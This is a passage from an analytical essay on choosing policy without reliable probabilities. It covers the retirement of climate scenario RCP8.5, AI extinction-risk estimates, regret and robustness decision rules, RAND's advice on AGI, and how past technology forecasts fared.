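Schneider had predicted this sort of mistake, and RCP8.5 is the best evidence for his view. The evidence is imperfect, because readers could have learned from the research literature that RCP8.5 lay near the top of the range, and many evidently did not look. A scenario's percentile among published scenarios is also not its probability. *Global-Change Scenarios* warns that researchers write scenarios for many purposes and often reuse earlier ones, so many scenarios may fall in one part of the range only because modellers found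 it interesting.

Criticism of RCP8.5 grew from 2017, when Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for the scenario. In 2020 Hausfather and Peters urged researchers to stop treating it as the most likely outcome. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended it in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020), pointing out that total emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of the scenario. This is a fair defence of its early years, but the scenarios had not yet diverged much, and critics mainly objected to how much coal RCP8.5 assumes people will burn decades later.

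In April 2026 the group that designs scenarios for the next IPCC assessment dropped SSP5-8.5, the updated version of RCP8.5. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) wrote in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* that emissions that high "have become implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. President Trump responded on 17 May with a post that included the words "GOOD RIDDANCE", according to Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns against regulation, argues in *RCP8.5* that the scenario had misinformed many costly rules. Climate scientists writing on the blog RealClimate (2026) answer that a new set of scenarios replaces the old one in every round and that researchers had expected this for years.

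The word "implausible" is a judgement about likelihood, so routine replacement does not explain it. But the judgement concerns the outlook in 2026 and does not mean that the scenario's developers made a failed prediction in 2011, since they had not offered one. The critics have a better case against the people who used a worst case as a forecast, a complaint that Hausfather and Peters made in 2020. Hausfather and colleagues also now accept that a tripling of emissions may never have been particularly plausible.

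The final scenarios came out in September 2026. *CMIP7 emissions scenarios out for IPCC AR7* (MatthewDahlhausen, 2026) reports that the set has no baseline and instead compares less, current and more climate policy, with about 2.9°C of warming under current policy. Van Vuuren and colleagues still decline to give probabilities, because the existing methods depend on judgements that "are not widely shared across the community". But they define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, and they expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between. The SRES team had refused even to rank its scenarios, so the modellers have moved some way towards Schneider's position.

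### Arguments for giving probabilities

People who want probabilities argue that every decision implies one. If a port authority builds its wall for half a metre of sea-level rise when a higher wall would have cost little more, it has acted as if a larger rise were improbable. Van Vuuren and Riahi summarise this view as saying that somebody will eventually judge how likely the scenarios are, and the only question is who and when. If experts decline to do it, the judgement is left to people who probably know less.

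A government's choice reveals far less about its beliefs than a stated probability would. A government that pays $1 billion to prevent a $20 billion loss may believe that the loss is 6% likely or 60% likely. Smith and Stern (2011) accept that nobody can calculate expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, without usable probabilities, but they maintain that governments can still act rationally on climate by managing risks. This seems right when a single precaution is cheap for the protection it gives. It is less convincing when a flood barrier, a vaccine stockpile and a power grid compete for the same money, because the government must then compare the risks with each other.

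Leaving out probabilities also doesn't keep readers neutral. *Global-Change Scenarios* reports that many users of SRES judged likelihood by counting scenarios or spread probability evenly over the whole range, and that most later studies used only two or three of the 40 scenarios. Readers who receive a high, a middle and a low scenario tend to take the middle one as a forecast, so many developers supply an even number. A vivid disaster scenario can instead draw attention away from the middle.

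But readers misread probabilities too. Lempert and colleagues warn that officials may take any distribution as a fact about the world, even if analysts produced it only to summarise their assumptions. Schenk and Lensink fear that a full distribution would draw attention towards scenarios that continue present trends. They prefer verbal descriptions, and think the SRES team would have given critics less to attack if it had labelled B1 "extremely optimistic" about growth in poorer countries. Such labels would have been an improvement, though they are nearly as vague as "could happen".

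Another argument for probabilities is that they make forecasters accountable. Across many forecasts, the truth should fall outside a 90% interval about one time in ten. A "plausible range" has no expected failure rate, so nobody can say how many misses would discredit the people who drew it. Defenders of scenarios can reply that no one will score a forecast for 2100 in time to use the result, and that observations do discredit some scenarios. Van Vuuren and colleagues, for example, found that many earlier low-emission paths no longer fit the trends of the 2020s. The SRES team could have attached probabilities to emissions in 2010 and 2020, which would have given readers a partial record by now. However, the IPCC cautioned that models built for a century are less suitable for a decade, so a poor score for 2010 might have been little guide to accuracy in 2100.

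### Arguments against giving them

The SRES team's main objection was that social futures have no reference class. The driving forces of emissions change over time and affect one another, and Lempert and colleagues note that the 21st century may differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th. Past frequencies would then be a poor guide. *Global-Change Scenarios* replies that researchers routinely make probabilistic projections of population and economic growth, and that people who know less can give wider ranges, though it questions whether very wide ranges would be useful. It also concedes that researchers make such projections badly, or not at all, for technological innovation. This is a serious concession for a transformative technology, because innovation is the main thing to forecast.

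Another objection is that the future depends on choices made by the people being advised. For example, experts might call high emissions unlikely because they expect governments to pass strict climate laws. A government might then conclude that the danger is small and drop its planned law, even though the experts had assumed the law would pass.

This is a good reason to keep a government's own choice out of the forecast it receives, but it does not apply to everyone. A port manager, for example, has no influence over global emissions and needs to know how much the sea will probably rise, given what governments are likely to do. *Global-Change Scenarios* adds that reflexivity also threatens scenarios without numbers, since readers may act on them too. It considers this problem most serious when scenario writers work closely with the officials who make climate policy.

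Some objectors would leave it entirely to users to judge how likely each scenario is. That can work when a few well-informed users can question the authors, as Shell's managers could question its planners. Most readers of a public report cannot do this, so if its authors have a view of the likelihoods and don't share it, they withhold something readers may need.

Assigning a probability to a single scenario also raises a logical difficulty, because a scenario that specifies exact population, income and energy use for every decade is almost certain not to happen. Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme, whose 2004 argument the IPCC summarises, accept that one scenario can be judged more likely than another if each stands for a cluster of similar futures. But the clusters need boundaries, and it is much harder to draw one between a "regional" and a "global" world than between emissions above and below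 20 billion tonnes of carbon in 2100.

The most familiar complaint about numerical probabilities is false precision. An expert who says "17%" seems to know something that an expert who says "unlikely" does not. But coarser estimates can discard information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament into a few broad categories, and the forecasts became less accurate. Most of the questions were about the following months or year, so the result does not show that anyone can distinguish 17% from 20% in forecasts for the end of the century.

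*Global-Change Scenarios* sensibly argues that the case for probabilities is strongest when a scenario's main output is one quantity, or very few, and weakest when it is a detailed story. The case is also stronger when readers are many and varied, because the scenario's authors cannot talk to them all. SRES began as a set of stories, but most users took only the emissions figures, sometimes with population and income. On this view, its authors had good reason not to assign a probability to "a more regional world", but less excuse for not saying how likely emissions of 30 billion tonnes were.

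### Probabilities that depend on a policy

Researchers have developed several positions between giving a single probability and giving none. The one most used in climate science is to give probabilities conditional on a policy or a storyline. Wigley and Raper's interval, for example, was conditional on governments adopting no policies against climate change.

Van Vuuren and Riahi describe how to combine storylines with probabilities when projecting emissions. Analysts use the storylines for questions they cannot assign probabilities to, such as whether the world globalises. Within each storyline, they estimate a range for every important input, draw values from those ranges and run the energy model 500 times. In their example, the 90% interval within a storyline spread about 40% around its central value, and three of the four storylines overlapped strongly, which a graph with a single line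 for each storyline would not have shown.

The same approach now gives probabilities for warming. Hausfather and colleagues report 841 runs of a simple climate model for a preliminary version of the new current-policy scenario. The median warming by 2100 was 2.8°C, with a 90% interval of 2.1 to 3.7°C and about a 2% chance of 4°C or more. In the high scenario, where governments repeal existing policies and clean energy spreads more slowly, the central figure was 3.3°C, with a range of 2.5 to 4.4°C.

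An official deciding whether to repeal a policy can use these figures directly. A port manager has to weigh the policies as well. Suppose that only these two courses are open and that the high scenario carries a 14% chance of 4°C or more, which is an invented figure but roughly fits the range. If the manager gives current policy an 80% chance and the high scenario 20%, then:

P(4°C or more) = 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.044

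With equal weights, the answer would be 0.08. So conditional probabilities let climate scientists report what they know without predicting politics, but some users must still predict politics themselves.

### Intervals of probability

If the manager refuses to weigh the two policies, they can conclude only that the chance is between 2% and 14%. This is an *interval probability*, also called an imprecise probability, which is a range of probabilities for one event. It differs from the 90% interval for warming, which is a range of temperatures with one exact probability. The chance that the event does not happen is also a range, from 86% to 98%.

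One interpretation defines the two ends of the range by bets. For a ticket that pays $1 if warming reaches 4°C, the lower end is the highest price at which the manager would buy, 2 cents, and the upper end is the lowest price at which he would sell, 14 cents. Between those prices he would do neither. Someone with an exact probability of 8% would buy at any price below 8 cents and sell at any price above it.

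An interval can be precise enough to settle a decision. If a precaution is worth taking when the probability is above 5%, a range of 8% to 30% supports taking it and a range of 1% to 3% supports not taking it. The manager's range of 2% to 14% includes the threshold, so it doesn't settle the decision. According to the IPCC, some theories respond with a rule that still gives each option a single value, while others accept that the two options may not be comparable. Critics of intervals worry that somebody must choose the ends, and an expert who cannot defend 8% may find it no easier to defend exactly 2% and exactly 14%. *Global-Change Scenarios* expresses doubt that adding layers of uncertainty about uncertainty achieves more than advising people to make ranges wider than seems necessary.

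### Possibility without probability

Gregor Betz, a German philosopher of science, goes further and asks experts to report possibilities. In work on climate prediction from 2009 onwards, he separates futures that researchers have shown to be possible, those they have shown to be impossible, and those they have not shown to be either. "Possible" here means consistent with everything we know, so to show that an imagined future is possible, researchers need a positive argument that nothing known rules it out.

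For example, scientists have good grounds to regard a sea-level rise of half a metre this century as possible. They can rule out a rise of 100 metres, because melting all the ice on Earth would raise the sea by only about 70. *Global-Change Scenarios*, written in the 2000s, discusses a rise of five metres from the loss of a major ice sheet. Scientists knew of a mechanism that could cause this but had not shown that it could act so fast. Betz's scheme would have placed the five-metre rise among the futures not ruled out, unless somebody had produced an argument either way.

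An expert panel that reports only what its models have produced leaves out dangers that nobody has yet managed to model, but it may fill its report with wild speculation if it includes everything that nobody has refuted. Keeping the lists separate lets a cautious official protect against unrefuted dangers while knowing that the evidence for them is thinner.

RCP8.5 shows how strict the scheme is. Cheap solar power makes a fivefold increase in coal use unlikely but not impossible, so it would not move the scenario to the list of futures ruled out. Proof that the ground contains too little usable coal would. Betz's scheme therefore has no exact equivalent of van Vuuren and colleagues' term "implausible."

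This strictness is also the scheme's main weakness. Van Vuuren and Riahi give the example of an asteroid that could destroy the Earth. People cannot tell whether to panic if astronomers report only that a collision is possible, but they can ignore it if the reported chance is one in a billion. A possibilist can accept that number, since astronomers have evidence for it, and keep the three lists for cases where nobody has such evidence. Even in those cases, officials with limited money will want to know which possible disasters to prepare for first.

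It can also be hard to show that a future is possible. Betz himself raised this problem in *Are climate models credible worlds?* (2015). Climate models contain assumptions that scientists know to be false, so producing a future in a model does not show that it is possible in the real world.

### Probabilities of extinction from AI

The same dispute exists over the chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction. Experts' estimates range from almost zero to near certainty. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base decisions on these estimates. They consider three ways to justify such an estimate.

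An inductive estimate relies on a reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor object that AI-caused extinction has none. Forecasters usually answer that this is a matter of degree, because every event is unique in some respect, and that they can combine several imperfect comparisons. They might look at how often new technologies have caused mass deaths, or at what happened to other species when humans arrived. But these comparisons suggest very different probabilities, so the estimate depends mostly on how the forecaster chooses between them. The objection seems sound against anyone who claims to have derived the probability from history alone.

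A deductive estimate comes from a theory. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion, even if no asteroid of that size has struck in recorded history. Nobody has a theory of AI and society that allows such a calculation. The nearest thing is an argument broken into steps, such as Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which assigns a probability to each of six premises and multiplies the probabilities. Splitting the question up helps readers find the step they disagree with, but Carlsmith supplies the six probabilities by judgement, so the result is not a deduction from known laws.

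That leaves subjective estimates, which Scott Alexander, a blogger who runs forecasting contests, had defended a few months earlier in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that if a person is well calibrated on many unrelated one-off events, such as elections, wars and court rulings, her estimate of 20% carries information even though none of the events will repeat. He also argues that a probability need not express how much evidence lies behind it. A forecaster can give 50% both for a coin she has tested and for a question she knows nothing about.

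Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some people forecast ordinary events well, but doubt that the skill extends to extremely rare ones. The arithmetic of scoring supports this doubt. If each event in a class has a true probability of 1 in 10,000 and a forecaster gives each one 1%, she overestimates the risk a hundredfold. Yet her Brier score is on average worse than a perfect forecaster's by only (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001, which is too small to detect in any real tournament. Checking her calibration would also take many questions. Even if 1% were correct and the events were independent, there would be a 37% chance that none of 100 occurred. That chance would fall below 5% only after about 300 questions.

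Forecasters could test themselves on hundreds of unlikely short-term events, which would at least expose large errors in their lowest probability estimates. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and others proposed another method, reciprocal scoring, in 2021. It rewards people for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say about a question that nobody can resolve in time. This encourages careful work, but the score measures agreement, and two groups can agree because they share a mistake. Neither method shows that people who are good at forecasting unlikely short-term events are also good at forecasting human extinction.

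Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about policy needs a separate argument. They hold that a democratic government should not restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that it should prefer measures that make sense whatever the risk turns out to be. Someone worried about extinction can object that declining to act is also a choice. An unreliable estimate may be too low, so its unreliability does not favor doing nothing. If the possible loss is large enough, even a very small probability would justify an expensive precaution.

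Reliability matters most in that last step. When the loss is treated as almost unlimited, the choice of policy depends heavily on whether the probability is one in a hundred or one in a million, and no forecaster's record can yet distinguish between the two. A measure that imposes little burden, such as requiring developers to report serious accidents, could be justified at either probability, but a worldwide ban on training larger models would be much harder to justify at the lower one, particularly if, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear, restrictions can create dangers of their own.

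## How to choose a policy when probabilities are missing

Most policies are harder to justify than a requirement to report accidents, because they cost more and do well in some futures but badly in others. Decision theorists have several rules for comparing such policies without probabilities, but people who agree on the facts can still choose different policies if they use different rules.

Suppose a ministry has three options. It can wait, prepare moderately by hiring experts and testing AI systems, or prepare strongly by also restricting the most capable systems and setting aside large reserves for people who lose their jobs. Its economists estimate the total loss for each option in three futures, counting both the cost of the policy and the harm it fails to prevent. The figures are invented and are in billions of dollars.

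| Policy | AI plateau | Gradual progress | Rapid progress | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Moderate preparation | 10 | 15 | 60 | 60 |
| Strong preparation | 40 | 35 | 30 | 40 |

Strong preparation costs most if AI stops improving, because the country then needs few of the restrictions and reserves.

### Three rules, three answers

The most cautious rule is to choose the policy whose worst possible loss is smallest. Under this rule the ministry prepares strongly and never loses more than 40. But the choice depends only on the worst figure in each row. If strong preparation led to a loss of 40 in every future, and waiting led to losses of 0, 0 and 41, the ministry would still prepare strongly, losing 40 more in two futures to lose 1 less in the third.

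Another rule, described by the American statistician Leonard Savage, is to choose the policy whose greatest possible *regret* is smallest. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have in the same future. If AI progresses rapidly, the smallest possible loss is 30, so a ministry that waited and lost 100 has a regret of 70. Under this rule, the ministry would choose moderate preparation.

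| Policy | Regret: plateau | Regret: gradual | Regret: rapid | Greatest regret | Greatest regret if a ban is also an option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 15 | 70 | 70 | 95 |
| Moderate preparation | 10 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 55 |
| Strong preparation | 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A ministry that has probabilities can compare expected losses. If it assigns 80% to the plateau, 15% to gradual progress and 5% to rapid progress, waiting has an expected loss of 0.8 × 0 + 0.15 × 30 + 0.05 × 100 = 9.5. The expected loss is 13.25 for moderate preparation and 38.75 for strong preparation, so the ministry waits. Three officials who agree on every loss in the table could still recommend three different policies.

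The regret rule has a known defect, shown in the last column of the second table. Adding a policy that is not chosen can change the choice among the others. Suppose somebody proposes banning all advanced AI, with losses of 90, 90 and 5. The ministry rejects the ban because its greatest regret is 90. But the ban lowers the best available loss under rapid progress from 30 to 5, so every other policy's regret in that future rises by 25. The greatest regret of moderate preparation becomes 55, while that of strong preparation stays at 40, so the ministry switches from moderate to strong preparation.

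Decision theorists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It matters in politics because an official who wants strong preparation can get it by proposing a ban that nobody will adopt. The other two rules can't be manipulated this way because they score each policy on its own. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) lists further faults that Savage himself described. In a group, for example, a view counts equally whether one member holds it or most do, and members can change the result by lying about the weight they give to each future.

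### Break-even probabilities

The ministry can also turn the question round and ask how probable rapid progress would have to be for each policy to be best. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the only possible futures are the plateau and rapid progress, and call the probability of rapid progress *p*. The expected losses are:

- waiting: 100*p*
- moderate preparation: 10(1 − *p*) + 60*p* = 10 + 50*p*
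- strong preparation: 40(1 − *p*) + 30*p* = 40 − 10*p*

Waiting and moderate preparation are equally good when 100*p* = 10 + 50*p*, which gives *p* = 20%. Moderate and strong preparation are equally good at 50%. So waiting is best below 20%, moderate preparation from 20% to 50%, and strong preparation above 50%.

An adviser who could not defend a figure of 31% may be willing to say that the probability lies between 25% and 45%, and that range is enough to settle the choice. A small error near a threshold also does little harm. If the true probability is 22% and the ministry waits, its expected loss is 22 instead of 21.

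When the table includes gradual progress again, waiting is best only if the probability of rapid progress is below 20% minus half the probability of gradual progress. If gradual progress is at least 40% likely, moderate preparation does at least as well as waiting, however unlikely rapid progress is. Officials who dismiss the possibility of rapid progress might therefore agree on moderate preparation with colleagues who fear it.

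*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a policy dispute in which reliable probabilities were missing. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a law under which the government covers part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that the law would cost taxpayers money, assuming that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. Analysts at RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The law saved money at almost any share above zero, so nobody had to predict exactly how generous a future Congress would be. Congress renewed the law.

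### Robust decision making

Most real problems have too many uncertain quantities for a small table. Robust decision making, which Lempert and others developed at RAND, tests policies in thousands of simulated futures, as the coastal town did with its flood barrier. The aim is to find a *robust policy*, one that does acceptably well across many futures, even if it is best in none. In their 2003 book, Lempert and colleagues applied the method to the question of how the world economy could grow for a century without ruining the environment.

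The analysts first run a model many times with different assumptions about things such as economic growth, the cost of cutting pollution and the behaviour of future governments. They would rather include some implausible futures than miss an important one. They then take a promising policy and search for futures in which it has high regret. One early candidate set pollution targets for rich and poor countries and enforced them whatever the cost. It did well in most of the futures they first looked at, but they found by searching further that it could fail badly if cutting pollution in poor countries cost more than about three times what it had in the past.

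Next, the analysts revise the policy to remove the weakness. Here they relaxed the targets whenever the annual cost exceeded 1% of GDP. They tested the new policy in 2,278 futures and found high regret in only 51. In the worst case they found, pollution grew unchecked and caused waves of epidemics.

Finally, they calculated how likely the 51 bad futures would have to be before a rival policy became the better choice. Each would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures, which would give the 51 a combined probability of about 19%. Officials can discuss that figure much more easily than a separate probability for every assumption in the model.

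The method still relies on some arbitrary choices. The break-even calculation weights all futures equally within the bad group and within the good group, much as Wigley and Raper did with emissions scenarios. The search also measures regret against the other policies on the list, so adding an extreme policy could turn an apparent success into a failure, as the ban did for the ministry. Lempert and colleagues accept that judgements of robustness depend on the available alternatives, and say that their model was too simple to support actual advice.

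### Signposts and a water plan

Many robust policies are adaptive. Planners act now, choose *signposts* (observations that would give them reason to change course) and decide in advance how they would respond.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California, adopted such a policy after working with RAND. Its 25-year plan from 2005 relied on using far more groundwater and recycled water, and did not account for climate change. Lempert and colleagues report that the plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases RAND simulated, meaning that its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate.

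The analysts then looked for what the failures had in common. Three of the six uncertain factors mattered, but only in combination: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the amount of rain seeping into the ground dropped by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. A study that varied one factor at a time would have missed this. Studies of AI policy can also miss the effects of combined factors. Convergence Analysis, a group that applies scenario planning to AI strategy, describes a paper by Hua and Belfield on EU competition law in which the factors formed 486 combinations. Hua and Belfield mostly assessed the law against each factor separately, because nobody could reason through all the combinations by hand.

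RAND next tested a version of the water plan in which the agency would compare projected supply and demand every five years and take corrective action if the gap exceeded a preset threshold. This change alone reduced the failures to about 30. The agency also chose to expand recycling and the storage of surplus water for dry years, which reduced the failures to 25. Adding every measure under discussion would have removed almost all the failures, but would have been harder to carry out.

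As with CFG's ten endings, these counts are not probabilities, because the analysts chose which climates to test. If the 25 remaining failures were all among the original 120, the revised plan would be less likely to fail however likely each climate is, but the totals don't show whether they were. The counts also come from a simulation, so the plan might perform differently in a real drought.

The ministry in the invented example could also use signposts. It could prepare moderately, monitor AI for warning signs and switch to strong preparation if it sees them, with losses of 12, 17 and 40. The worst loss is no higher than that of strong preparation, and the greatest regret is only 12. If the plateau and rapid progress are the only possible futures, this policy is best whenever rapid progress has a probability between about 17% and 74%, so a very rough estimate is enough. But if the ministry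 misses the signs, it has paid for monitoring and still suffers the losses of moderate preparation, about 62 under rapid progress.

### RAND's advice on AGI

Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AGI in their RAND review, which was drafted mostly by language models. They report correcting errors in the drafts, including citations of papers that did not exist. The advice is mostly argument, which outsiders can judge for themselves.

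In their review, Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios and to stop debating precise probabilities. They want governments to prepare for the early arrival of AGI as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. They separate policies that make sense whenever AGI arrives, such as building expertise and testing AI systems, from those that depend on the timing. For example, strict near-term safety rules are based on the assumption that AGI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs is based on the assumption that it is not.

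The review then matches each kind of policy to a kind of evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI systems have been shown to do, even before anyone sells them. Support for research should continue regardless of forecasts. Help for workers can respond to measured job losses, but governments need to build the programmes in advance because retraining schemes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up.

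Sarma and colleagues also suggest that governments should revise plans that assume AGI is far away if AI systems could complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automated more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that would set off a fixed response, because people often disagree at the time about the significance of a new capability, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully anticipate. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to last for years, and no single milestone of this kind changed policy dramatically.

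This flexibility has drawbacks. The water agency could measure the gap between supply and demand and had decided what size of gap would require action. AI companies are best placed to know how much of their research AI does, but Sarma and colleagues expect them to hesitate to share the figure. A trigger that leads only to a discussion may also have as little effect as the earlier milestones did. A government could reduce this risk by committing to decide by a deadline, without fixing the decision in advance.

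The review is also cautious about the common argument that governments should plan for early AGI because preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. It objects that the harm from restrictions is diffuse and hard to measure, since nobody can list the inventions that people never pursued, and that the argument could justify almost any precaution. The ministry's table supports this caution. Moving from waiting to moderate preparation makes the outcome 10 worse in a plateau and 40 better under rapid progress, so the argument supports that step. Moving from moderate to strong preparation makes the outcome another 30 worse in a plateau and another 30 better under rapid progress. The possible loss and gain are equal, so the argument doesn't support the second step.

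Even the policies that the review calls robust could fail in the fastest scenarios. Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and Sarma and colleagues concede that many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready by then. They conclude that governments should start immediately and prioritize the measures they can carry out quickly.

### Resilience and "AI as Normal Technology"

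Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on extinction probabilities. They propose an alternative in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. But since others expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, they look for policies that would still make sense if their own view were wrong.

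In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend *resilience*, which means acting now so that society can limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to restrict the most powerful AI to a few trusted organizations. They argue that nonproliferation concentrates power in a few companies and creates single points of failure, since a flaw in one model can harm everyone who depends on it. It may also leave a country poorly prepared if the restrictions fail and dangerous systems spread.

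Some of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor favour, including accident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences against cyberattacks, would help under either view of AI. The value of others depends on which view is right. Releasing powerful models openly encourages competition and gives defenders better tools, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that it could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

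Their argument gives more reason to doubt the losses in the ministry's table than the probabilities. Strong preparation relies on restricting access to the most capable systems. If the restrictions failed, the loss from strong preparation under rapid progress might be 70 instead of 30. Moderate preparation would then be better in all three futures, so no probabilities could justify strong preparation.

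The ministry can apply the break-even method to this disagreement too. If the only futures are again the plateau and rapid progress, and rapid progress has a 60% chance, strong preparation is best only if the restrictions have more than a 75% chance of working. Somebody who fears superintelligence might reply that moderate preparation would lose far more than 60 under rapid progress, which would lower that threshold. Either way, the disagreement would be about how well restrictions work, and governments can find some evidence on that from past attempts to control other technologies.

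### Does choosing the scenarios already rank them?

Critics can object that all these methods rely on judgments of likelihood from the start. If planners prepare for AGI by 2030 but not for an alien invasion because they think AGI is more likely, they have implicitly ranked the futures by likelihood before the analysis begins.

Whoever draws up the list of scenarios can determine which policy is chosen without stating any probabilities. In the ministry's table, if an official removes rapid progress as too far-fetched, the policy with the smallest maximum loss changes from strong to moderate preparation. If another official removes the plateau, the policy with the smallest maximum regret changes from moderate to strong preparation.

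RAND's review is open to this objection. Sarma and colleagues tell planners to focus on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, and "plausible", like the climate modellers' "implausible", is a judgement about likelihood. The review largely assumes that current AI trends will continue. It calls the conditions for a long stagnation plausible but does not develop that scenario in detail. This is a reasonable limit for a review of AGI forecasts, but a government that took all its scenarios from the review would have none for the first column of the ministry's table.

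Deciding that a scenario deserves a plan takes much less knowledge than ranking all the scenarios. A government may sensibly plan for a war that it considers 5% likely and not for a mild recession that it considers 50% likely, because stakes matter as well as likelihood. It only needs to judge that the war is likely enough to justify the cost of planning.

Robust decision making also postpones most judgements of likelihood until people can see what depends on them. In the 2003 demonstration, the worst case for the revised policy was one in which future governments in poor countries cared nothing about their people's health. Lempert and colleagues suggest that participants in a real exercise might reject such a future as not credible. Judging a worst case is more manageable than judging thousands of futures in advance, but people who already favour a policy have a motive to call its worst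 case absurd. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who chooses a policy implicitly treats the futures in which it fails as unimportant. In their 2004 essay on climate policy, they call the approach in many respects more subjective than predicting first, because people have to decide openly which dangers to leave themselves exposed to.

Narayanan and Kapoor can largely avoid the objection for accident reporting, which is cheap and useful in every future under discussion, but not for open models, which help in one future and may do great harm in another. Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning for AI but concedes that a strategy will probably work in some scenarios and fail in others, so planners must then decide which scenarios are more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor have made that decision and spend much of their essay defending it. Someone who rejects their forecast still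 has good reason to support accident reporting, but much less reason to support the open release of the most powerful models.

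## How past long-range forecasts turned out

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, while others expect it to do so within a few years. Governments have to decide how far to rely on either forecast, and one way to judge is by how well people have foreseen such changes before. Several researchers have compared forecasts made decades ago with what happened. Most of the old forecasts did not include probabilities, so the researchers could do little more than count how many came true.

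### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to grade each prediction. Predictions that had come true got a 1 if they were remarkable and a 2 if they were good. A 3 meant the innovation might still happen, a 4 meant the prediction was wrong, and a 5 meant the expert could not imagine what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a prediction as accurate if its average grade was 2 or better.

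About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. The experts gave their best grades to the forecasts of cheap, high-capacity communication around the world, pervasive use of computers in business, television direct from satellites, and many uses of lasers. They gave their worst to those of human hibernation, digging with nuclear explosives, and cheap defences against ballistic missiles.

Forecasts about computers and communication scored about 80%, compared with about 45% for the whole list. Albright advises forecasters to look for technologies that keep getting more capable and cheaper, because falling costs let more people experiment with them.

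The pass mark was fairly strict. If six judges scored a forecast 2 and two scored it 3, it failed with an average of 2.25, even though three quarters of the panel thought it had come true. The judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true, and they disagreed most about loosely worded ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), Luke Muehlhauser tried to work out how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their main list. They described a shorter list of "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so each item on the main list should have had a probability above 83%. Muehlhauser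 concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident.

He also gives reasons for doubt. Kahn and Wiener said their book did not try to predict any particular aspect of the future, and some items were so radical that it is hard to believe they expected nearly all of them to happen. The items were also not independent tests. Two of the four worst-rated forecasts were about hibernation, one for hours or days and the other for months, and anyone wrong about the shorter period would also be wrong about the longer one. Still, the gap between 83% and 45% is large, and overconfidence seems the most likely explanation. No one knows whether other informed people in 1967 would have done better, because they were not asked about the same 100 items.

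### RAND's Delphi study and other old reports

In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published the results of RAND's first large attempt to forecast science and technology with the Delphi method. They expected that by 2000 automation would have advanced from menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". More specifically, the panel expected that around 1990 a machine would be able to understand standard IQ tests and score above 150. No such machine existed by 2000.

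The study's other forecasts also did badly. Carie Mullins checked them in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), along with forecasts from 15 other documents published between 1967 and 2000. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, commissioned her work and chose the documents. Mullins and her team extracted 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, and found enough evidence to check 435 of them. They counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. For example, a 1980 forecast for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1994 and 2006. By this rule, 152 of the 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded.

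| Method behind the forecasts | Forecasts checked | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating measured trends | 80 | 38 | 48% |
| Judging trends without numbers | 37 | 15 | 41% |
| Computer and economic models | 109 | 41 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 40 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 61 | 10 | 16% |

(The table omits 15 forecasts from two methods with very small samples.)

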